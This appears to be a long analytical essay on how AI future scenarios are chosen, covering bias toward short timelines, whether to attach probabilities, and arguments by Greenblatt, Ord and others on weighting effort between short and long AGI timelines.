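Adding branches may also change how readers see the ends of the range. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies with 9,671 participants, who chose objectively more extreme products from larger sets. A larger set tends to have several options near each end, so each seems less extreme. If this holds for scenarios, splitting a slow branch into late arrival and a lasting plateau would make readers take both more seriously. That would help if they have been ignoring the slow end, but it could also lead them to overrate it.

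Neutral names stop authors from signalling which branch to discount. The IPCC gave its storylines simple labels, such as A1 and B2, to avoid stressing their good or bad features. But such labels are hard to remember, and readers may replace them with worse ones. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls its three scenarios "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" change. These names are easy to remember, but the word "extreme" may lead readers to dismiss that scenario before they know how likely it is. Dates or plain descriptions, such as "AGI in 2035" or "AI does five-day software jobs", avoid both problems.

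Authors can also write two branches for each trajectory, so that no single story is in the middle. GO-Science's second edition comes close, with two slow branches, two medium ones and one fast one. Pairing branches shows readers that events depend on more than the pace of AI. But it nearly doubles the work, and readers may assume that every branch is equally likely, which in GO-Science's case would give slow and medium progress 40% each and fast progress 20%.

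None of these changes helps if the actual outcome falls outside the whole range of scenarios. In the Long Now Foundation's *Scenario planning for the long term*, Schwartz recalls that his consultancy presented "good", "better" and "best" scenarios for Mexico two weeks before the peso collapsed. Adding a fourth optimistic scenario would have left no middle one to pick, but the clients would have been just as unprepared.

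### Should authors state probabilities?

The argument for stating probabilities is that readers will otherwise supply their own. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls all four of the OECD's branches plausible and leaves readers to guess the odds. Probabilities also let an author include an unlikely branch without seeming to predict it, and they show when the middle branch isn't the most likely.

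In 2000, the IPCC argued that a single "best guess" scenario was neither desirable nor possible, because it thought the future was inherently unpredictable and expected people to disagree about which scenarios were likelier. But it also treated all four of its storylines as "equally possible", which many readers will take to mean 25% each. It is hard to discuss a set of scenarios without implying something about how likely they are.

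Disagreement among forecasters is a stronger reason against publishing one probability than against publishing several, because an author can give a range without deciding who is right. Karger and colleagues' groups gave the rapid scenario average probabilities between 13% and 18%, and individual answers varied more widely.

Attaching numbers to scenarios does have drawbacks. Some numbers are weakly supported. Metaculus and FLI published forecasts alongside their four scenarios for 2030, but only five or six people answered the average question, and the organisers warned against treating the results as fully authoritative. Numbers also get separated from their definitions. Murphy and colleagues' first release gave 28% for a near-plateau that the scenario didn't describe. The wording was later corrected, but a reposted copy still has the original. Officials can also use a low probability as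 an excuse to skip the branch in which their policy fails.

For AI, the probability of some branches depends on what readers do. If governments adopt a treaty because a scenario alarmed them, the scenario's original probability no longer applies. Authors can address this by stating what the probability assumes, as the AI Futures Project does when it forecasts assuming no deliberate slowdown.

On balance, a set meant for planning should give probabilities from at least two named forecasters, with the date of each forecast and the range of futures that each branch represents. A set meant only for stress tests needs less. Korinek had earlier said that each of his scenarios had more than a 10% chance. That was enough to justify testing a policy against all of them, and too vague for anyone to mistake the middle one for a forecast.

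## How do authors and institutions affect which branches get written?

For a possible future to reach readers as a branch, somebody has to want to write it, an institution may have to agree to publish it, a writer has to turn it into a story, and the story has to find an audience. Plateaus and late arrivals could drop out at any of these steps for reasons unrelated to how likely they are. But they may also be rare because authors write what they expect, and few of them expect AI to stall.

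### Who chooses to write

Suppose one in five potential authors expects human-level AI within five years, and these people are four times as likely as the others to publish a story about it. Half of the published stories will then have short timelines, even though every author is sincere. Showing that authors believe what they write therefore doesn't rule out this kind of bias.

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives several reasons to expect published predictions to favour early dates. People prefer to say things that others don't already believe, which favours both very early and very late dates. When a danger seems close, people are keener to speak about it and publishers are keener to print what they say. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to enter the field and become the experts whom others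 quote.

The remaining reasons concern which predictions get counted. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A dataset of AI predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. Similarly, if ten people write books about 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it by 2050 will mention it. Scenario sets have the same problem, because an author who expects AGI in 2045 but writes about 2030 has no reason to mention it.

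AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing public statements with surveys, in which people give a date whether or not it is striking. The median date was later in surveys, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate.

AI Impacts found larger gaps between kinds of forecaster in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. The median AGI researcher in the MIRI dataset expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, and people outside the field seemed to expect it later still. AI and AGI researchers supplied 29 of the 41 statements from 2000 onwards that AI Impacts counted. It put the resulting bias at "decades", but by its own reasoning the gaps are an upper limit on that bias, since AGI researchers may have expected AI earlier because they knew more.

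In an older study of the same dataset, *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found no difference between expert and non-expert predictions. Of the 257 predictions they examined, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Among these, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

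Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the column they had apparently used to identify experts actually recorded the kind of reasoning behind each prediction. As a result, Kurzweil and others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then supplied new figures.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
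|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Selection would produce this pattern, but the groups are small. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If those sizes are right, 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers chose the 10–25 year range. Chance alone would put at least 7 AGI researchers in that range about one time in nine.

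These results describe an earlier generation of forecasters. A date about twenty years away lets forecasters work on something that seems relevant with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. *AI 2027* took a much greater risk by choosing a date less than three years away. Recent events suggest that part of the old gap came from insiders' knowledge. If selection had made insiders far too optimistic, their recent forecasts should have failed badly, but in Todd's comparison they did not.

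Surveys can also miss sceptics who refuse to answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called its questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who hadn't responded by email and got three more answers. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group, which gives no sign of hidden sceptics, but the other 25 still didn't answer.

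Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and took steps to reduce and measure this kind of bias. The median answer gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues. That is two decades later than the date in the title of *AI 2027*, a much wider gap than AI Impacts estimated between public statements and surveys. However, *AI 2027* is a single story rather than a sample of public statements, and its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027.

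The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the clearest case of people choosing not to write scenarios. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society gradually. In a guide on their newsletter of the same name, they report that the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, then in 2035 or 2045, and considers their lack of concrete scenarios a weakness. They reply that such forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the team's worldview, and compare it to trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

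Two of the people best placed to write a slow branch therefore reject the format. But their decision can't explain why the plateau branch is missing, because they don't expect capabilities to level off. They think AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep rising rapidly.

Lifland had the opposite attitude to scenarios. He told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team saw a gap to fill, because nobody had written a full account of AI's development that the team found plausible. The team also wanted a wide audience, and thought a danger would feel more real in a story than in an abstract argument. Making a danger feel real is a stronger motive for people with alarming forecasts than for people who expect little to happen. The wish to fill a gap now favours slow stories, since well-known fast ones already exist.

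### What an institution will publish

Institutions can leave out a branch even if their staff consider it likely. When the Centre for Future Generations, which is unusually open about its method, cut its list of factors to nine, it dropped those it considered too far upstream or downstream in the chain of causes. It classed the usual explanations for a stall, such as a data wall, chip shortages or a public backlash, as upstream because it thought they mattered mainly through their effects on other factors. Dropping them avoided counting the same development twice, but it also means nobody can tell from the nine answers whether a stall is a delay or a ceiling.

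The think tank also removed futures that were less useful to policymakers. It left out any future in which anyone can download powerful AI but nobody misuses it on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. The notes list the excluded combination as open models with inadequate guardrails, which seems to be the opposite of what the text describes, so outsiders can't reproduce the selection exactly. A team could reject a plateau for the same reason, since officials would have less to do in a calm future. The think tank kept its plateau, perhaps because it had room for up to ten narratives.

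Expert panels can make scenario sets resemble one another. The think tank consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry to stay independent of commercial interests. The panel included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the contributors included Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD's set, and Tom Davidson of Forethought. The think tank had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after their feedback it added an ending in which the rivalry lasts without open war.

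Even so, two of the best-known writers of short-timeline stories reviewed this set, which is one of only three in the tally with a plateau. The options that staff give a panel may matter more than its members' views. GO-Science's experts, for example, voted on a list with no plateau.

The think tank decided against assigning likelihoods to its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and study the decisions that could lead to it. As a result, readers can't tell whether it left out a future because that future was improbable or because it was less relevant.

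Fixed policy horizons exclude late AGI arrivals, but they don't explain why scenario sets include early ones. Four of the six sets that end by 2030 include an arrival, although short horizons should make branches without AGI more common, since an author who expects AGI in 2045 should describe a 2030 without it. A wish for balance explains this better. An institution that wants a range from slow to fast will include an arrival even if its staff doubt AGI will come that soon. It will also want a slow branch, but a slowdown is usually enough, so it doesn't need to add a plateau.

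Balance also influenced *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that two endings would appeal to a wider range of readers, and that the team worried a single ending would make the team look more confident than it was. But the two endings differ in how good the outcome is, not in their timelines.

There is little documentation of funders or companies influencing which branches get written. The AI Futures Project accepts donations, and Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before leaving and calling for more transparency from AI companies. Davidson used to work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. *Europe 2031*, a story about Europe falling behind in AI, has eight authors who describe themselves as researchers, think-tankers and investors, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*. These facts show connections and possible interests, but not that a funder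 or company added or removed a branch.

### Does a plateau lack a plot?

In a scenario with fast AI progress, each new system can bring the next crisis. In a plateau scenario, the events have to come from companies, schools, courts and voters, whose behaviour is harder to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* was remarkably accurate about technology but mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects, as he has acknowledged. They think the social effects of even existing AI are unpredictable three to five years ahead. A careful author might therefore avoid writing a plateau scenario without thinking it dull or unlikely.

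However, the Centre for Future Generations has written a plateau scenario, in which Europe builds on open-source AI as American investment stalls. Attention shifts to smaller, cheaper models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities. A market crash and a change in which countries benefit provide plenty of material. But one of the scenario's two endings depends on a breakthrough, so only half of it shows what a writer can do with AI that stays the same.

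Slower progress is easier to turn into a story. Romeo Dean, who contributed to *AI 2027*, later published *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), which he calls his "mainline" scenario. In it, AI doesn't reach the level of a superhuman coder until 2032, and the years before AGI are full of events. Companies compete for users because they need the data, and the combined annualised revenue of the top four passes $1 trillion in 2028. China develops its own advanced chipmaking machines, American unemployment reaches 7–8% and AI becomes the top social issue.

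Dean's story still ends with superintelligence. It splits in 2032 into a fast takeoff of a few months and a slow one of about 18 months. He wrote it on three Sundays and considers the endings weak, so it also shows that a rough alternative scenario doesn't take a year to write.

Sometimes authors abandon an outcome because they can't make it believable. Lifland said the *AI 2027* team spent some time on a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment during a pause of two or three months. The team couldn't find realistic geopolitical assumptions for a longer pause, so it published a version in which people get lucky. This could be a failure of storytelling, but when people who know the subject well can't find a plausible route to an outcome, that may also be evidence that the outcome is unlikely.

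A Gizmodo writer who has published a book of hypothetical scenarios claims that speculative writing starts with an apocalyptic ending and works backwards. The *AI 2027* team worked forwards, one period at a time. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that both *AI 2027* and *What 2026 Looks Like* were his best guesses at what would happen, not attempts to entertain or to prove that everyone will die.

This is good evidence that the authors believed their story, but it doesn't explain why they spent a year on that future. Lifland partly explained this when he told AXRP that slower takeoffs are plausible but in some cases harder to analyse, and that they feel less pressing because people can do something about them later.

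### What gets read

Frightening stories have reached powerful readers, and Gizmodo concludes that people remember ideas that scare them. It reports that the US vice president says he has read *AI 2027*, and that members of the European Parliament have read *Europe 2031*. It also says that Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, about unemployment among office workers, caused stocks to dip.

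These examples do not show that readers want an early date for superintelligence. Citrini's story is about lost jobs, and *Europe 2031* is about a continent's dependence on foreign technology. A plateau could be alarming too, if pension funds had invested in AI and lost money. Gizmodo also chose stories that had gone viral, so its examples leave out frightening stories that few people read.

Slower futures also have a large audience. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that far more people read both works than the two teams had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, quickly became the most influential work either had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book for 2027. Prospect described the essay as important but "much less hyped". However, the essay is an argument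 with no dated story, so its success doesn't show whether people would read a slow scenario.

A few people have written slower scenarios. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) responds to the *AI 2027* team's call for alternatives and depicts a future in which AI causes serious dangers without reaching superintelligence. Lifland said the alternative scenarios people submitted were less exciting than the team had hoped, though he didn't name any. Even if readership figures for these stories were available, they would be hard to interpret, since a slow story could have fewer readers because less work went into it, rather than because of its date. *AI 2027* had three full-time authors by its last nine months, a famous blogger to rewrite it and its own website, whereas Dean's story took three days.

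Likes on the AI Futures Project newsletter allow a rough comparison between posts from one publisher. The announcement of *AI 2040* had 200, the most of the twelve posts the newsletter listed from December 2025 to early October 2026. A December post on the project's new model had 188, when the authors' median forecasts were later than they had been at the publication of *AI 2027*. The April post that moved their forecasts earlier had 165. Subscribers show no obvious preference for early dates, but they already follow the group, and older posts have had longer to collect likes. *AI 2040* is also about a deliberate delay, so its popularity isn't evidence about how readers would receive a plateau scenario.

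### Telling bias from honest disagreement

If authors report their beliefs, their stories should differ in the same way as their forecasts, and to some extent they do. *AI 2027* was set in Kokotajlo's most likely year, and Dean's later story followed his central view.

Lifland gave about a 20% chance that getting from an automated coder to superintelligence would take more than ten years, but neither *AI 2027* nor Dean's story has a takeoff that slow, and *AI 2040* has a long delay only because governments impose one. The omission alone proves little, because two stories chosen at random from Lifland's forecast would both leave out such a future 64% of the time. His explanation is better evidence, because he considers slow takeoffs plausible and so must have reasons other than disbelief for giving them less attention.

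Plateaus make up about 4% of the branches in the tally, but authors rarely say how likely they think a plateau is, so nobody can yet tell whether that share reflects their beliefs. If they gave a plateau a 3% chance on average, the share would roughly match, but if they gave it 15%, there would have to be another reason for writing so few. They might still have chosen this deliberately, since an author can have good reasons to write about an unlikely but dangerous future instead. Authors could make the comparison possible by writing down their probabilities before choosing branches and publishing them with the scenarios.

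Published probabilities may not reflect an author's full view either. In a footnote to a comment on *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one forecaster explains that they usually state probabilities closer to what they would believe without deferring to others. They do this to stop people from copying one another's forecasts. Deferring gives them a slightly wider distribution and a later median, though they don't think the difference matters much. Authors should say whether their probabilities take other people's opinions into account.

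Even if every author's branches matched their beliefs, the published sets could still be skewed by who chooses to write. To test that, a funder could pick forecasters at random and pay each to write the future they find most likely. If late arrivals and plateaus were much more common in these stories than in the published sets, the choice of authors would probably be part of the reason. At Dean's pace of three days per story, twenty forecasters would need sixty days of work in total.

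## Do short timelines deserve more scenarios because they are more dangerous and more open to influence?

An author who thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive soon can still have a sincere reason to write almost entirely about short timelines. If AI that arrives soon would be more dangerous, and people could do more about it, scenarios set in 2028 may deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify.

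Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, stated this case in full in a 2026 comment on *Broad timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Greenblatt argued that most people who work on AI risk should focus on short timelines. His argument has five premises:

- Early arrival is riskier, and effort usually achieves more where the risk is higher.
- Fewer people will have prepared for it.
- Plans are easier to make for a world that still looks like today's.
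- Work aimed at short timelines stays useful if AI arrives late, more than the reverse.
- Early arrival is likely enough to matter.

He also expects people to think more practically about near-term events. These points all support a conclusion about where to put effort, but concluding that short timelines deserve more scenarios requires a further step.

### How likely does early arrival have to be?

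Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Ord uses a more demanding milestone, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He gives it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. His median is 2038, but he told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

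If early arrival has a 20% chance, effort aimed at it has to achieve four times as much as effort aimed at later arrival to be equally worthwhile. At 50%, the two only have to be equally effective. Early arrival is likely enough to matter on either forecast, but the other premises have to be much stronger on Ord's. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, so on their forecast the other premises would have to be stronger still.

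### Does more danger mean more influence?

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney calls one version of the danger premise "firefighting". It starts from a low overall risk of catastrophe. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, while later arrival carries a 2.5% risk. The total risk is 8%, and 6 of those 8 percentage points come from early arrival. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe would therefore look first at early arrival, even though it is less likely than later arrival.

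But people may not be able to reduce risk where it is greatest. Delaney also describes the opposite case. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely, and expects humanity to survive mainly if timelines are long, works on those futures. Both cases fit a logistic curve, on which a given effort improves the odds of survival by a fixed proportion. The table shows the effect of a 10% improvement in those odds.

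| Risk before the effort | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 30% | 2.0 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.4 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 99% | 0.1 percentage points |

In the firefighting example, the effort reduces risk about nine times as much if AI arrives early as if it arrives late. If the risk were 99% for early arrival and 50% for late arrival, the same effort would reduce risk about 24 times as much in the late case. The premise therefore holds only if early arrival is dangerous but not hopeless. Greenblatt acknowledges that the premise depends on his views about risk and about which measures work best.

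A short timeline also rules out some measures. If a company were a few months from fully automating its research, its managers and some officials could still change what happened, but nobody could negotiate and build an international inspection system in that time. One reader of Ord's essay concluded that people should put more effort into lengthening timelines, because the sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to have solved alignment.

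The most important decisions may also come well after AI reaches a given level. A 2026 post in the newsletter Multiplier proposes asking when those decisions will fall, and reports estimates that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation: 15% of "decision importance" before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Although Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research an even chance by early 2031, his weights put 60% of decision importance after 2032. Danger alone doesn't account for his preference for short timelines, which depends on people having more influence in them.

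The post accounts for leverage by tripling the weight of the years before 2029 and dividing the weight of those after 2036 by three, which raises the share before 2029 from 15% to 44%. In its example, someone chooses between a policy job now and a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 but makes each later year, through 2036, 40% more productive. On Greenblatt's weights, the degree scores 63 points and the job 60, but including leverage changes the scores to 60 for the degree and 87 for the job. The post adapts its multipliers from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey and says they may be "totally wrong".

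People also disagree about how much of the work should aim to prevent a catastrophe and how much should aim to improve a future without one. Greenblatt's favourite counterargument is that a large share should aim to improve that future, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. He doesn't currently accept either claim, though he is very unsure. Forethought leans towards long timelines for this kind of work, partly because the world is then more likely to survive and benefit from it.

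### Are short timelines more neglected?

This premise has the longest history. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much if done decades early, since it could easily address the wrong problem. Work that recruited people, raised money or improved the field's direction could be worth ten times more if done early. Expert surveys at the time gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, so he recommended favouring this groundwork for the next decade and doing more direct research later.

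Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do some direct research now. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many others will be able to help if it arrives late. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work on it adds roughly the same chance of a solution, so an extra year of work is worth less when the total is larger. Suppose a problem gets 100 researcher-years before an early deadline and 1,000 before a late one. One more year is then worth ten times as much if the deadline is early.

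Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving in the five decades after that ("later"):

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ relevance to later) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, they made work on the soon problem about 3.3 times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought arrival that soon much less likely.

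This result assumes that today's work doesn't attract more work. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that it does, so that a 1% increase in the work done so far stays a 1% increase for good. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on the eventual total. With a median estimate of 3 for the ratio between those amounts, soon work was worth only 0.66 times as much as later work (0.22 × 3).

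Growth has opposite effects in the two models, and people who argue about timelines disagree in the same way. An extra person matters less in a late future if the field will grow anyway, but more if that person causes the growth. The effective altruism community, which includes many people concerned about AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to Forethought. Nine more years at those rates would make it between 2.4 and 7.5 times as large. That growth gives a researcher reason to focus on 2028, when the field would be smaller, and a recruiter reason to plan for 2035, when the people they bring in would have had time to recruit others.

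The estimates also varied so much that the first model makes soon work worth anywhere from 0.12 times as much as later work, using the lowest estimate for every term, to 153 times as much, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt took the models as only weak evidence for shifting effort towards early arrival. His figures don't transfer to the present debate either, because Forethought's dates of 2027, 2035 and 2045 all fall within 20 years of its note's publication and would all count as "soon".

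Neglect may not fall steadily as timelines get longer. In 2020, when his own timelines were getting shorter, Kokotajlo asked on two forums, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* One suggestion among the answers was that both very short and very long timelines are neglected. Very long timelines would be neglected because an AI winter would have come, people would have stopped thinking about AI, and those who warned about it would have lost credibility. On this view, medium timelines would have the most people working on them.

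People can also confuse a neglected timeline, where little total work is done before the deadline, with a field that is small today. A reader of Ord's 2014 essay argued that people who start early take the easiest problems and leave harder ones to those who follow, so starting early doesn't in itself increase what anyone adds. This objection defeats an appeal to how few people work on AI safety now, but not Cotton-Barratt's first model, because that model compares the total work done before each deadline.

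### Is a world like today's easier to plan for?

If AI arrived in 2028, Ord would expect much of the world to look familiar, with the same American president, the same main companies and similar technology. By 2035, a financial bubble might have ruined the leading companies, and export controls might have pushed China to build a better chip industry of its own. AI might also have caused double-digit unemployment and completely changed what voters would accept. The large language models at the centre of today's plans did not exist nine years before he wrote.

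In the 2020 discussion, familiarity was a reason to favour short timelines. People concerned about safety already worked at the companies most likely to build advanced AI soon, so they could have much more influence on an early project than on a later one, which a less sympathetic company or a national government might run.

Familiar conditions aren't always favourable, though. Delaney points out that if the current US administration is unusually unlikely to accept advice on AI regulation, the political prospects are better on longer timelines. A near date doesn't guarantee familiar conditions either. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* includes the argument that AI will cause large economic and social changes before it becomes superhuman, which could make today's work on institutions irrelevant by the time it matters. Even the near-term scenario *AI 2027* wrongly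 predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026.

Planners can respond to an unfamiliar future by preparing in more general ways. Ord wrote in 2014 that money, political influence and public supporters remain useful whatever the final problem is. He now recommends that people who take long timelines seriously spend less time following which company is ahead, and be more open to ideas that wouldn't work today. Near futures are easier to plan for in detail, which matters for work that needs detail, such as testing a particular company's safeguards. It matters much less for training people or building an institution.

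### Does work carry over from one timeline to another?

Greenblatt expects work on short timelines to transfer "pretty well" and to do little harm if AI arrives late. Delaney adds that people who plan for too early a date still have time to change their plans, while people who plan for too late a date may not.

The best evidence against an easy transfer is a list by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) separates "no regret" actions, which help no matter when AI arrives, from actions that would be serious mistakes if it arrived late. The first four rows of the table follow Clark, and the last follows Delaney.

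| Work | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing, economic monitoring, better security at AI companies | Useful, but almost certainly not enough | Useful |
| Extreme security at AI companies | Makes theft and sabotage less likely | Slows progress, and companies may abandon it as too burdensome |
| Compulsory testing before release | Catches imminent risks | Adds friction and may provoke a backlash |
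| Publicity about specific misuses | May get policymakers to act | May look like a false alarm and make later warnings less effective |
| Building careers and recruiting people | Mostly too slow | Pays off well |

The work that transfers best is the work people would do anyway. The choices in the next three rows distinguish someone who is really betting on short timelines, and they have real drawbacks if AI arrives late. A reader of Greenblatt's comment raised another drawback. AI companies can use the claim that advanced AI is coming soon to justify racing to build it first and make it safe, and their competition then brings the danger closer.

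Work aimed at long timelines can also be useful if timelines are short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can start research now that would take humans decades, and AI agents can finish it in a few years. This works only if someone directs the agents to that research, so its supporters have to persuade the leaders of AI companies that it is worthwhile. A critic accepted that a half-finished research programme is better than none. But the critic thought short timelines still made such work about ten times less useful in practice, because the same hours could go to problems with existing systems.

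So the asymmetry Greenblatt describes is probably real for technical research. It is weak for policy, where a measure that suits 2028 can use up the goodwill needed in 2035. It reverses for projects that need many years, such as building a movement, because one that starts in 2032 can't recover the six years of growth it missed.

### Ord's case for covering the whole distribution

Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he advises acting on the whole range, so he isn't arguing for long timelines. He warns in particular against treating uncertainty as permission to choose a convenient date. A minister who did so would be like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also think it could credibly stay quiet. Waiting for the uncertainty to go away is no better, because by then it will probably be too late for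 anything but crude measures.

Ord's best-known example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write and publish and then to have an effect. With a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so Ord no longer thinks AI is too close for another one to be worthwhile. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

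The 80% figure accounts only for the chance of being too late. Suppose that work which pays off immediately has three times as much leverage if AI arrives within five years as it does otherwise. A quick project then gains from the early futures that the book misses, and it beats the book if its value before counting the extra leverage is more than 57% of the book's original value. If leverage were the same in both cases, the project would have to exceed 80%. Ord accepts that today's neglect of AI safety can matter more than the risk of finishing late, so the two calculations are compatible.

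He supports the case for slow projects with examples from his own circle. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, has gained more than 10,000 members since he co-founded it in 2009. AI governance was one researcher's idea for a new field a decade ago and now employs hundreds of people. These examples show how much slow projects can achieve, but both were successes. Including organisations that closed after three years would give a better sense of the average result.

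*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* starts from longer timelines and reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that people should work on ways to save humanity if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, as well as ways that would help if it comes in the next 10.

Commentators also disagree about whether people already hedge enough against early arrival. Ord thinks that governments and the wider world do too little, but that specialists hedge strongly and may even be betting on an early date. One reader disagreed about the specialists. In that reader's experience, a lot of research on problems other than alignment assumes long timelines, and almost no reports discuss how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. The *Multiplier* post takes a middle position and says the field's division of effort is probably not far from the post's own leverage-weighted shares. None of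 the three gives figures, and Delaney suggests working out how much effort each timeline currently receives.

That missing figure matters because whether a timeline is neglected depends on how much others are already doing about it. If nine in ten specialists already plan for arrival before 2030, the next person may do more good by planning for 2040, even if all of Greenblatt's premises are true.

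### From more effort to more scenarios

Even if the argument succeeds and most effort should go towards short timelines, it doesn't follow that most scenarios should depict them. An hour spent researching one problem can't be spent on another, but thousands of people can use the same story. On the *About Us* page of the *AI 2027* website, the AI Futures Project invites people to run its tabletop exercise, in which participants act out how events might unfold. The same story also gives policymakers and critics something definite to discuss. The number of scenarios a timeline needs depends much more on how many different things people have to learn about it than on how many people are working on it.

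Suppose that, after weighting for leverage, 90 people work on short timelines and 10 on long ones, and that the first good story about either timeline improves the work of each person working on it by the same amount. The first story about short timelines is then worth nine times as much as the first about long ones. A second story about short timelines will repeat much of the first. If it adds less than a ninth of what the first one added, the next author should write about long timelines.

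The published record suggests that short timelines already have several scenarios. Six of the twelve sets counted earlier include an arrival within about five years, while two include a medium timeline and two a long one. Single stories such as *AI 2027* add to the imbalance. *AI 2040* does less to correct it than its title suggests, because superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in that story if governments did nothing. It is mainly a plan for surviving a short timeline. Greenblatt is one of its six named authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, and helping to write it was consistent with his argument.

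For scenario writing, the familiarity of the near future is also a reason to give long timelines more scenarios. If the world of 2028 will look much like today's, readers can imagine much of it without help. They need more help with 2045, when the leading country, the technology and the public mood could all be different. These differences could combine in many ways, so it would take more scenarios to cover long timelines as thoroughly as short ones.

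However, scenarios about long timelines are hard to write well, even if readers need them. The *Multiplier* post objects that research on long timelines has to speculate about circumstances that may be quite unlike today's, so it is both less neglected and less tractable. A month-by-month account of 2044 would almost certainly be wrong. If AI hasn't arrived by 2032, authors can write about 2045 then, with six more years of evidence, whereas a story about 2028 is of little use unless it appears soon. This is Ord's point about nearsightedness applied to scenarios themselves, and it is the best reason to write short-timeline scenarios first.

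Long-timeline scenarios can't all be left for later, because people must make some decisions now that make sense only if AI arrives late. A student choosing a long training course, a funder founding an institute and a parliament passing a law to last twenty years can't use a scenario published in 2032. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, calls for stress-testing policy proposals in concrete detail. A scenario that reaches superintelligence in 2027 can't provide that test for a proposal that takes until 2035 to have its full effect.

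Such a test may not need a long story. *AI 2040* took most of the AI Futures Project's time for a year, and the team hesitates to begin another because "these megaprojects take so much time". Several mini-scenarios in *AI 2040* cover alternative plans in less detail and end without a definite outcome. One of them, Plan S, aims for a much longer delay. A participant in the online discussion described it as an attempt to gain more than 25 years.

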